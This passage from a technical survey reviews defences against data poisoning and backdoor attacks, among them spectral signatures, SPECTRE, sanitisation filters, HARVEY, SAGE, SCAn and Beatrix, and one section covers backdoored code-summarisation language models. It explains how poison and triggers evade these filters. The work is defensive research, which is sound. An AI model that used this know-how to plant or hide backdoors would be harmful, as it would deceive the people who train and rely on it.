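Too much poison makes detection harder because it pulls the class average towards the poisoned samples, which shrinks the gap in scores. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and we ignore the spread within each group, the poisoned score is $((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^2$ times the clean one. That ratio is 100 when the poison is one eleventh of the class, 4 when it is a third, and 1 when it is half. Tamang's results on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set, which correspond to those three shares of the target class, the spectral score had an AUC of 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545.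 The AUC at 10% is close to chance, although the attack succeeded almost every time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues list 36 attacks on CIFAR-10. Each added 250 or 500 images to one class, with a pixel or a small shape as the trigger. A single round of removal eliminated every poisoned image in 20 attacks. Between 0 and 57 poisoned images remained when the attacker had added 250, and between 0 and 7 when the attacker had added 500.

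Before filtering, the ASR was between 74.2% and 99.9%. After retraining, it was between 0% and 8.3%, and never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 93.3% both before and after filtering. A network of a different design gave similar results.

The filter left the most poisoned images in the attacks with the weakest backdoors. The attack with 57 images left had the lowest initial ASR, 74.2%, and the one with 24 left had the second lowest, 83.3%. This fits the idea that a network that relies heavily on a trigger also represents it strongly. If that were always true, the filter would mainly miss the least effective attacks.

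A varied class should be harder to filter, because its clean samples already spread widely. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding images of cars with a trigger to it. In all eight runs the filter found every poisoned image, and the ASR fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%. In the reverse attack, with poisoned pets labelled as cars, it missed at most six poisoned images. But as with the merged digits in the activation clustering experiments, the network had not learned to tell cats from dogs, so its representations probably varied less than the photographs did.

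### Clean data removed from every class

The removal rule discards clean images however well the scores work. To catch 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the method removes 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 2,250 in total, which is 4.5% of the training set. Even if it removes all the poisoned images, it also discards 2,100 clean ones, 14 for every poisoned image. Of the clean images discarded, 2,025 come from the nine classes that contained no poison.

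With classes large enough to supply the quota, the share of the training set removed is

$$1.5 \times \text{poisoning rate} \times \text{number of classes}.$$

The number of clean images removed therefore grows with the number of classes. These are the images furthest from their class average along the class's main direction of variation, so they are not a random sample.

Qi and colleagues found that with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the filter discarded 4.2% to 4.5% of the clean data. Clean accuracy after retraining fell by at most 0.4 percentage points in seven of the eight attacks, but from 91.8% to 86.1% in the other. With 300 poisoned images, the filter discarded 8.5% to 8.9% of the clean data for five attacks. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, it discarded about 18% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 25% at 0.5%. The formula gives 19% and 32%, probably because some classes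 have too few images to fill the quota.

On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, the filter removed 15.0% of the images, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. The loss is larger than in the attacked sets because the assumed number of poisoned images was larger. Removing 15% takes 750 images from each class, which corresponds to an assumed 500 poisoned images instead of 150. In the other runs, the removal budget matched the actual amount of poison. In practice, a defender doesn't know that amount and has to choose a budget large enough for the worst attack they want to stop, so the unpoisoned run is closer to ordinary use.

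The same rule would discard a lot of clean data from the face collection with 1,283 people. A defender who correctly assumed 57 poisoned photographs would remove 86 from each person, or about 110,000 of the 600,000 photographs. The training set would lose everyone with 86 photographs or fewer.

### Why the strongest direction can miss the poison

Later tests suggested that the filter can miss strong backdoors as well as weak ones. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) compared spectral signatures with its own defence, using attacks on the "deer" class of CIFAR-10. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned, all from the deer class, so spectral signatures did not have to identify the poisoned class.

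| Attack | Poisoned images | Found by spectral signatures | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 |
| Three different pixels, one per image | 500 | 147 | 486 |
| Faint stripes across the image | 500 | 19 | 493 |
| Clean-label, with images altered to be harder to recognise | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Clean-label, with images altered to be harder to recognise | 125 | 1 | 125 |

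The striped trigger had an ASR of 97.5%, so a strong backdoor does not guarantee a high score. In the one-pixel attack with 125 images, spectral signatures removed only clean deer images. This increased the poisoned share of the class, and the ASR rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after retraining.

Spectral signatures can miss poisoned samples when the clean data varies much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a class's clean samples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the attacker's samples make up 2.5% of the class. If the poisoned samples lie 8 units from the clean average in the narrow direction, they are eight standard deviations away and should be easy to find there. However, they raise the variance in that direction only from 1 to about 2.6, while the variance in the wide direction is 100. The top singular vector therefore points along the wide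 direction, in which the poisoned samples look ordinary. Hayase and colleagues found that the poison in their experiments often lay in such low-variance directions.

Whitening removes this difference in scale. It subtracts the mean from every representation and then rescales the space so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If a defender whitens the example class using the mean and covariance of its clean samples, those samples have a variance of 1 in both directions. The poison raises the variance in its own direction to 2.6, so that direction now stands out.

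The defender does not know which samples are clean, though, and whitening with the statistics of the whole class partly hides the poison, because it shrinks the variance in the narrow direction to 1, including the extra variance from the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates, which are designed to stay close to the clean values even when some samples are corrupt.

### The steps of SPECTRE

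SPECTRE first uses the top $k$ singular vectors to reduce the representations of a class to $k$ dimensions, because a robust covariance estimate in $d$ dimensions needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The representations in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions, so with 10% poison ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) the estimate would need more than a billion samples, ignoring constant factors. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images.

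It then estimates the clean mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ by repeated trimming. The algorithm looks for a way in which the samples vary more than bell-shaped data with the current covariance should, discards the samples responsible, and recalculates. It stops when it finds no large excess. Each reduced representation $h_i$ then becomes

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu).$$

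The last step is to score the whitened samples. One option is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$, which treats all directions equally. Another is the squared position along the top direction, as in the original method. Squared length includes much irrelevant variation when the poison lies in only a few directions, and a single direction misses poison that spreads over several. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score. With $\tilde\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i \tilde h_i \tilde h_i^\top$, the covariance of the whitened samples, the score is

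$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the greatest variance in any direction, and $\operatorname{Tr}(Q)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$, only sets the scale. $Q$ gives each direction a weight that grows with its variance. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the squared length divided by $k$, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the direction of greatest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives that direction $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a direction with variance 1, the value expected for clean data.

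With 500 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, this score missed none, while squared length missed 3 and the top direction alone missed 118. With 62 poisoned images spread over three triggers, this score and the top direction each missed 5, and squared length missed 22.

In ablation experiments, whitening with a robust covariance instead of the ordinary one more than doubled the number of poisoned images SPECTRE found in two attacks. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. In the striped-trigger attack with 250 poisoned images, it found 2, 105 and 248, respectively. Several clean-label attacks were easier, and the ordinary covariance worked just as well against them.

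### What SPECTRE must know or estimate

SPECTRE also removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples, so the defender still has to supply that number. SPECTRE estimates the number of dimensions $k$ and the target class from the data.

No fixed $k$ worked for every attack. The method removed on average 76.5% of the poison with 20 dimensions and 86.8% with 100, but each setting failed almost completely against at least one attack. Too few dimensions can leave out the direction that separates the poison, while too many add directions in which the clean data is too irregular for the robust estimate. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values. For each value, it removes the suspected samples, whitens the full class using the covariance of the remaining data, and calculates the average quantum entropy score. If the removed samples were the poison, the remaining data represents the clean class well,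 and the poisoned samples get very high scores. SPECTRE then chooses the value with the highest average score. This raised the average share of poison removed to 98.2%, with 87.1% in the worst case.

The same comparison, made across classes, identifies the target class. In the main experiments, it was correct for every attack with an ASR above 33%. Removing samples from one class instead of ten preserves much more clean data. For six ordinary attacks with 150 poisoned images, Qi and colleagues measured a 0.2% loss of clean data, with at least 96% of the poisoned images found.

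However, SPECTRE always selects one class, even if none is poisoned. On the unpoisoned set, Qi and colleagues found that it removed 1.5% of the images, or 750. If all of them came from one class, as the rule implies, that class lost 15% of its images. If the attacker has poisoned two target classes, SPECTRE removes nothing from the second, and if it selects the wrong class, all the poison remains. On traffic signs, it found none of the poison in three of the four ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues tried.

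Hayase and colleagues also found that SPECTRE could fail when they changed the source and target classes. In an attack that used 125 dog images labelled "cat" and three different trigger pixels, SPECTRE found only one of the poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was 66.8%, compared with 53.3% without any defence. Spectral signatures and activation clustering found six and two, and left ASRs of 51.6% and 65.5%, respectively. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations in a layer before the one they examined. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, a 2023 study, tested SPECTRE on small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison in some cases on house-number images but was at most 50% accurate on another collection, STL10.

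The theoretical case for robust whitening came a year after the method. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) assume that clean and poisoned representations both follow bell-shaped distributions. They measure the distance between the averages after whitening with the clean covariance $\Sigma_c$, and show that filtering works if

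$$\lVert \Sigma_c^{-1/2}(\mu_p - \mu_c) \rVert \ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi},$$

where $\xi$ limits the poison's own variance relative to the clean data and $c$ is a constant. When the poisoned share falls from 10% to 0.1%, the required distance grows by a factor of at most 1.7. In the condition for spectral signatures it grows tenfold. The result also requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ samples, so scarce data remains an obstacle.

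The few poisoned samples that a filter misses may be harmless after one retraining run but become harmful if training continues. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, often over thousands of rounds. In experiments with this setup, SPECTRE removed most of the malicious contributions in each round, but the few it missed accumulated. With 15% of participants malicious, the attack success rate on handwritten characters eventually reached 99%.

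### More directions for code models

Researchers who study models for program code have tried the simpler extension of scoring samples along several singular vectors instead of one. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applies the filter with one to five vectors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests up to 50 on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The poisoned samples taught these models to give one fixed description whenever a trigger appeared in the code.

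At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average ASR after retraining was 10.8% with at least ten directions, compared with 97.8% with one to three. The covariance argument predicts this, since a small poisoned group is unlikely to determine the top direction. At higher rates the advantage disappeared. With one to three directions, the average ASR was 75.9% at a 5% rate and 90.1% at 10%. Both figures were slightly lower than with ten or more directions, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

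Earlier studies of code models usually used ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many samples as they assumed were poisoned. Le and colleagues found that other settings worked better in six of the nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate they tried. In one of the six, the usual setting left the ASR at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4.3%. They also made a limited check on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate. Changing from ten to 50 directions, along with other adjustments, halved the ASR for two kinds of trigger and left it at 100% for the third.

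They identified the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the ASR, which requires knowing the trigger. The share of poison found, which other studies often use as a quicker guide, had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the success of the defence, where 1 is perfect agreement. The share of the remaining data that is clean did better, at 0.76. But calculating either share requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a defender can tune the filter this way only on attacks they have simulated.

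## Data sanitisation by distance, neighbours and training loss

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for the structure that poisoned samples form in a trained network. Data sanitisation, an older and simpler method, deletes whatever looks unusual and trains on the rest. A sample can look unusual because it lies far from its class average, because its neighbours carry other labels, or because a model fits it badly. The reasoning is that poison closely resembling clean data would hardly change the model, so effective poison should stand out. Attackers have found ways around each of these tests, and for backdoors it often works better to look for samples the model fits unusually well than for those it fits badly.

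### Distance from the class average

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse two filters for problems with two classes. Let $\mu_y$ be the average of the clean samples with label $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ the average of the other class. The sphere filter keeps samples within a fixed distance of their class average. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two averages:

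$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sphere}} = \{(x,y) : \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{slab}} = \{(x,y) : |\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y\}.$$

The defender chooses the limits $r_y$ and $s_y$ to discard a certain share of the data, for example 30%.

The sphere becomes a weak filter when samples have many features. If each feature has a variance of 1, a typical clean sample lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from its class average, where $d$ is the number of features. That distance is 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels, and about 300 for a film review described by which of 89,527 words it contains. A sphere wide enough to keep the clean samples also lets an attacker move a poisoned sample that far in a single harmful direction. The slab limits movement only along the line between the two class averages.

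Steinhardt and colleagues then calculate a certificate, an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do despite the filter. They measure damage by the loss $\ell$, a number that grows the worse a model fits a sample. With $n$ clean samples $D_c$, $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones and a filter that keeps the set $\mathcal{F}$, the average loss on ordinary test inputs is at most about

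$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\ +\ \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The second term assumes that every poisoned sample is as harmful as the filter allows. The limit holds only if the test loss is close to the training loss and if deleting clean outliers hardly changes the model. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks. Because the calculation uses the clean data, it is a way to compare filters in advance and cannot guarantee the safety of a model trained on suspect data.

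The two filters together worked well on images when they used the true class averages. Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell ones from sevens and dogs from fish, and added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

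A real defender has to estimate the averages from the poisoned data. The certificates for the image sets still held with 5% poison, but at 30% the error rose from 1% to 40% on digits and to 22% on dogs and fish. The poisoned samples had shifted the class averages and tilted the slab, which let in poison that the original filter would have rejected.

### Coordinated poison

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, extended the test to five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and the slab, with averages estimated from the poisoned data. The others removed samples far from their five nearest neighbours, samples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and samples far from the few main directions in which the data vary. (Spectral signatures does the opposite of this last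 filter and removes samples far *along* the main direction.)

None of the existing attacks tested got past the filters, but new attacks designed to evade them did. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, these attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24% and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. A small group of poisoned samples can pass a neighbour test because its members are near one another. Filters based on averages are less affected by such groups, but the attackers could choose samples just inside their limits. The poisoned samples did not need a high loss either, because the final model had learned to fit them.

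These attackers knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the training algorithm or the loss function without the attackers' knowledge, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other four remained ineffective.

Both papers study poison meant to raise a model's overall error. This requires changing many of the model's predictions, so the attacker usually needs more poison and more knowledge than for a backdoor. The certificate does not directly help against backdoors, because it bounds the loss on ordinary inputs, where a backdoored model performs well.

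The filters' weaknesses do carry over to backdoor attacks. Poison can distort the averages used to detect it, and samples that each look normal can still do harm in combination. A backdoor attacker also has an easier task, because the trigger can be an ordinary feature. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* that one standard outlier detector caught from all of the poison to almost none, depending on how common the trigger's values were in harmless files.

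One response is to judge samples in groups instead of one at a time. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) cluster the training data on selected features and repeatedly score the clusters to isolate suspicious ones. They report that this reduces the success of clean-label backdoors in malware and network-traffic classifiers by up to 90%, without needing trusted samples.

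### Neighbours with other labels

A neighbour test can use labels as well as distances. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents such a test, designed for clean-label attacks that have no trigger. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image, for instance to label a certain plane as a frog. The poisoned samples are photographs that still look like frogs and are labelled "frog", but their representations lie close to the plane's.

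Deep k-NN finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training sample in the representation and drops the sample if the most common label among them differs from its own. With $k = 5$, four images labelled "frog" might fare as follows:

| Image labelled "frog" | Labels of its five nearest neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with one other poisoned image nearby | 4 plane, 1 frog | Dropped |
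| Clean, typical | 5 frog | Kept |
| Clean, with a large area of sky | 3 plane, 2 frog | Dropped by mistake |
| Poisoned, with five other poisoned images nearby | 5 frog | Kept by mistake |

A larger $k$ corrects the last mistake. With $k = 11$, the same poisoned image has five poisoned neighbours and six planes, so the filter drops it. In general, removing a tight group of $m$ poisoned images among planes requires $k > 2(m-1)$. This works only if there are enough planes nearby. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found that the vote usually failed when poisoned samples outnumbered those from the target's true class, and that larger values of $k$ discarded more clean samples.

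Peri and colleagues report that, with a well-chosen $k$, the method identified virtually all the poisoned samples from two attacks and removed only a small percentage of clean images. It is less suitable for backdoors because when poisoned samples group together under the target label, each one's label matches those of its neighbours.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) describes EPIC, a defence that compares gradients instead of representations. A sample's gradient indicates how to change the network's weights to reduce its loss. In these attacks, poisoned samples work only if their gradients are close to that of the mislabelled target image, which separates them from the rest of their class. During training, EPIC repeatedly picks central examples, called medoids, in each class and assigns every sample to the nearest one. It then drops medoids that have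 no other sample assigned to them. This is meant to remove the poisoned samples that make the attack work and leave the harmless ones, but a clean sample with an unusual gradient can also be isolated and dropped.

### High loss and low loss

A poisoned sample's loss depends on what the model has learned. If the model was trained only on clean data, a stop sign that carries the trigger and is labelled "speed limit" has a high loss. Once a model has learned the trigger, it predicts "speed limit" for that image, so the loss is low. The loss filter in the experiments by Koh and colleagues discards high-loss samples after training on all the data. Against an ordinary backdoor, it would tend to delete difficult clean samples and keep the poisoned ones.

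Meta-Sift, introduced by Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, relies on poisoned samples having high loss under a model trained on clean data. Since the defender has no clean data to train that model, Meta-Sift searches the training set for a subset that could be used instead. It can confidently select about 5% of a dataset as clean, which would be about 2,500 images in CIFAR-10, but its precision falls as the selection grows. This is enough to start many of the detectors that need trusted samples, but it leaves the other 95% unsorted.

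Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, use the opposite signal. Networks usually learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task, so a very low loss early in training is suspicious. To widen the difference, they replace the usual loss of each sample with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell.$$

While a sample's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss falls below $\gamma$, the sign changes and training raises it. The loss of most clean samples therefore stays around $\gamma$, but the trigger's stronger effect on training can still bring the loss of poisoned samples well below it. The model learns the ordinary task badly if $\gamma$ is too high, and the two kinds of sample do not separate if it is too low.

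After this early stage, which typically lasts 20 passes through the data, the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. If 10% of the data is poisoned, removing these samples still leaves at least nine tenths of the poison in the training set, so the method also uses them to undo the backdoor. It continues training on the remaining data, then trains the model to increase its loss on the isolated samples until it no longer connects the trigger with the target class.

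In tests by Zhao and Wressnegger (*Two Sides of the Same Coin*, 2025), anti-backdoor learning reduced the average ASR of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from almost 100% to 11.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5%. On traffic signs, the ASR of two of the six attacks stayed above 97%. They tried six values of $\gamma$ for each attack and kept the best. A defender who does not know the trigger could not choose $\gamma$ by its effect on the ASR.

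### Repeating the split

A fixed loss cut-off fails because some clean images are as easy to learn as the poisoned ones. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all have a loss below the cut-off. If 2% of the clean images are equally easy, the filter also flags 990 clean images, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones. Flagging a fixed share of the training set has a similar problem. DBD, an earlier defence in Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison, always treats half of the training set as suspect. At a poisoning rate of 10%, its precision cannot exceed 20%, even if it finds every poisoned image.

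HARVEY uses low-loss samples to train a model that recognises the backdoor well but does almost everything else badly. It first trains an ordinary model on all the data and takes the half with the lowest loss. If 10% of the data was poisoned and nearly all of the poison is in that half, almost 20% of that half is poisoned. HARVEY then trains a new reference model on this half and, for one pass, trains it in reverse on the other half so that it unlearns the ordinary task.

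The reference model then scores the whole training set again. For this, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = C\,\bigl(1 - p(y \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and $C$ is a constant. The usual loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, has no upper limit and so no obvious midpoint. Here, the cut-off $C/2$ simply flags every sample whose label gets a probability above one half. The number flagged can change from round to round. The half of the flagged samples with the lowest loss becomes the training data for the next round, which strengthens the backdoor in the reference model and further reduces its grasp of clean images. In one attack that Zhao and Wressnegger followed closely, the split stabilised after about ten rounds.

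By then the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also flags most of that class's clean samples. HARVEY recovers many of them by rescoring the flagged set with the first round's reference model, which retains some ability on the ordinary task. It then trains a final model on the samples that the two steps classed as clean.

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in every attack. With the same network as in the comparison above, the average ASR after retraining was 0.9%, and clean accuracy was 93.6%, nearly the same as without a defence. But the filter also removed many clean images. In one attack with a small coloured square as the trigger, it found all 5,000 poisoned images, but only 55.7% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it discarded about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of the clean data. On unpoisoned data, the method reduced accuracy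 by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network.

Most of these experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%, so roughly half of the target class was poisoned and the first split had many poisoned samples to separate. Zhao and Wressnegger report that the method also works at lower rates. At 20%, the ASR stayed below 2% in the four attacks they tried, but clean accuracy fell to between 89.6% and 92.1%. They also tried to mislead the filter by adding many copies of one clean image, which a model learns as easily as a trigger. The ASR stayed below 3%, but the filter discarded more clean data and accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%.

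### Comparing samples with verified examples

In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), an expert verifies a few training images as clean or poisoned, and the defender compares all the others with them, without assuming that poison has a high or low loss. On CIFAR-10, the default is 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones from the class that contains the poison.

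So few examples would not be enough to train a classifier. Han and colleagues therefore train a network on a separate image collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. During this training, the network has to predict the class of some images from their similarity to others, which is also how SAGE later detects poison. For each image $i$ in the suspect data, the poison score is a weighted average over the verified set $G$:

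$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $z$ is an image's representation. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples count. SAGE removes images with a score of at least 0.5.

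For example, let $\tau$ be 10. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.85, so SAGE removes it. An image with a similarity of 0.6 to both poisoned examples, 0.9 to the two clean ones of its own class and 0.3 to the other 18 clean ones scores 0.05, so SAGE keeps it.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with three earlier filters on clean-label attacks without a trigger. They used three attacks at three strengths, each with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, and ran each of the nine settings 20 times. The table gives the range of the nine averages. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of runs.

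| Defence | Poisoned images found, of 500 | Clean images removed | Runs in which the attack still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 272–506 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 186–188 | 0–20% |
| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 895–976 | 15–60% |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 8,736–20,115 | 0–15% |

Deep k-NN stopped most attacks although it found less than half of the poison. This fits the claim behind EPIC that only some poisoned samples matter. EPIC was nearly as effective as SAGE at stopping the attacks but discarded up to 40% of the training set. The comparison is least fair to Meta-Sift, which is meant to select a small clean subset, but which Han and colleagues used to remove the 1,000 lowest-ranked images.

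In the runs that trained a network from scratch, clean accuracy was about five percentage points lower with SAGE than without a defence. Having less training data probably explains little of this drop, because deep k-NN removed fewer than 250 images in the same runs and accuracy fell by about as much.

SAGE was less successful against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks that poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the training set. SAGE reduced the ASR from 91.2% to 13.1% for one attack, but only from around 90–94% to between 27% and 46% for the other three. Activation clustering and SPECTRE reduced the ASR further on the first attack, but with lower clean accuracy, and they left it at 56% or more on the other three.

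The choice of verified clean images strongly affects how much clean data SAGE removes. In a separate experiment without triggers, it wrongly removed about 180–220 images when the verified images covered all classes equally, and about 1,500–2,200 when Han and colleagues drew them at random. A random draw of 20 images misses 1.2 of the ten classes on average. If the draw contains no clean frogs, the closest examples to an ordinary frog may be the poisoned ones, which also look like frogs. Covering every class takes more work as the number of classes grows. In the face collection with 1,283 people, two clean examples per person would mean verifying 2,566 photographs.

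The defender also has to find the first poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a test by Zeng and colleagues in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels looked right. At that rate, and with 1% of the data poisoned, an inspector would have to check about 1,400 random images to recognise two. Those two must also resemble the other poisoned images. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They did not test this, or what happens when an inspector mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one and adds it to the verified set.

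## Detectors that use trusted samples or test the model's responses

SAGE needs verified poisoned samples, which are hard to find. Clean samples are easier to get, because a defender can collect and label a few dozen per class in-house. Some detectors compare every training sample with these trusted clean samples. Others alter the input or the training process and check whether the model's responses change as much as they normally would. Most detectors in this second group also use trusted samples, though often only to decide how much change is normal.

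### SCAn and Beatrix

Activation clustering examines one class at a time, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. In their attack, the trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds triggered images of that class under the target label, plus "cover" images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with the features of the source class, and the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones. On German traffic signs, activation clustering wrongly flagged none of the clean classes when the trigger was an ordinary one. With a source-specific trigger it flagged 77.5% of them. (Both figures are for a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned classes.)

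SCAn, the defence from the same paper, models the representation $r$ of a sample in class $t$ as

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of the class and $\varepsilon$ is variation that follows the same distribution in every class. Faces are the motivating case, since smiles and poses vary in much the same way from one person to the next. The defender can therefore estimate the covariance of $\varepsilon$, written $S$, from the trusted samples of all classes together.

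SCAn then splits each class into two groups that share this covariance and measures how much better two averages fit than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{g(r)})^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_{g(r)})\Big],$$

where $g(r)$ is the group to which $r$ belongs. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ has the same effect as SPECTRE's whitening. A class counts as poisoned if its $J_t$ lies far above those of the other classes. On the source-specific attack, SCAn wrongly flagged only 0.15% of the clean traffic-sign classes. It also picked out the target person in MegaFace, a collection with very many people and few photographs of each, when a tenth of the images were trusted.

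If the split is correct, $J_t$ is roughly $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ for a class of $n$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the poisoned share and $D$ is the distance between the groups in units of the shared variation. With 10% poison, the factor in front of $D^2$ is 450 in a class of 5,000 but 4.5 in a class of 50. Small classes and small poisoned shares both weaken the signal. Tang and colleagues estimate that when SCAn screens incoming inputs one by one, it must process about 50 triggered inputs before it reliably catches the next.

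SCAn compares averages, so it has trouble when the poisoned and clean averages nearly coincide. This can happen if every image has its own trigger. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, address this case by also looking at how features occur together. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a map of where one feature appears in the image. With one channel per row of the matrix $v$, the Gram matrix

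$$G = vv^\top$$

has a large entry wherever two channels respond strongly in the same places. Its average over many samples depends on their covariance as well as their mean, so two groups with the same mean can still differ. Beatrix also calculates versions of $G$ from higher powers of $v$, which emphasise the strongest responses.

For each entry, the defender finds the median over the trusted samples of a class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. A sample's score measures how far its entries fall outside a range of ten MADs on either side of the median. Extreme values barely affect medians, so the method tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. It still identified the target class when up to 16% of the 30 trusted images per class were poisoned.

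Ma and colleagues tested both methods on traffic-sign models in which each image had its own trigger. SCAn's F1 score for identifying the target class was 36.9%, down from 96.2% with a fixed trigger, while Beatrix's fell only from 96.8% to 91.1%. Beatrix also correctly identified the target person in a face model trained on almost 400 photographs of each of 100 people.

### SCR: subtracting what trusted samples can explain

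Beatrix applies one normal range to a whole class, which can hide poison if the class is varied. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, instead build a separate clean comparison for every sample. As in activation clustering, the representations come from a network trained on the suspect data. Let $h_i$ be the representation of a suspect sample with label $c$, and $h^r_j$ those of the trusted samples of class $c$. SCR looks for the weighted average of trusted samples that comes closest to $h_i$:

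$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j h^r_j\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

The term with $\lambda$ discourages the method from putting all the weight on one or two trusted samples. What remains after subtraction is the residual,

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j h^r_j .$$

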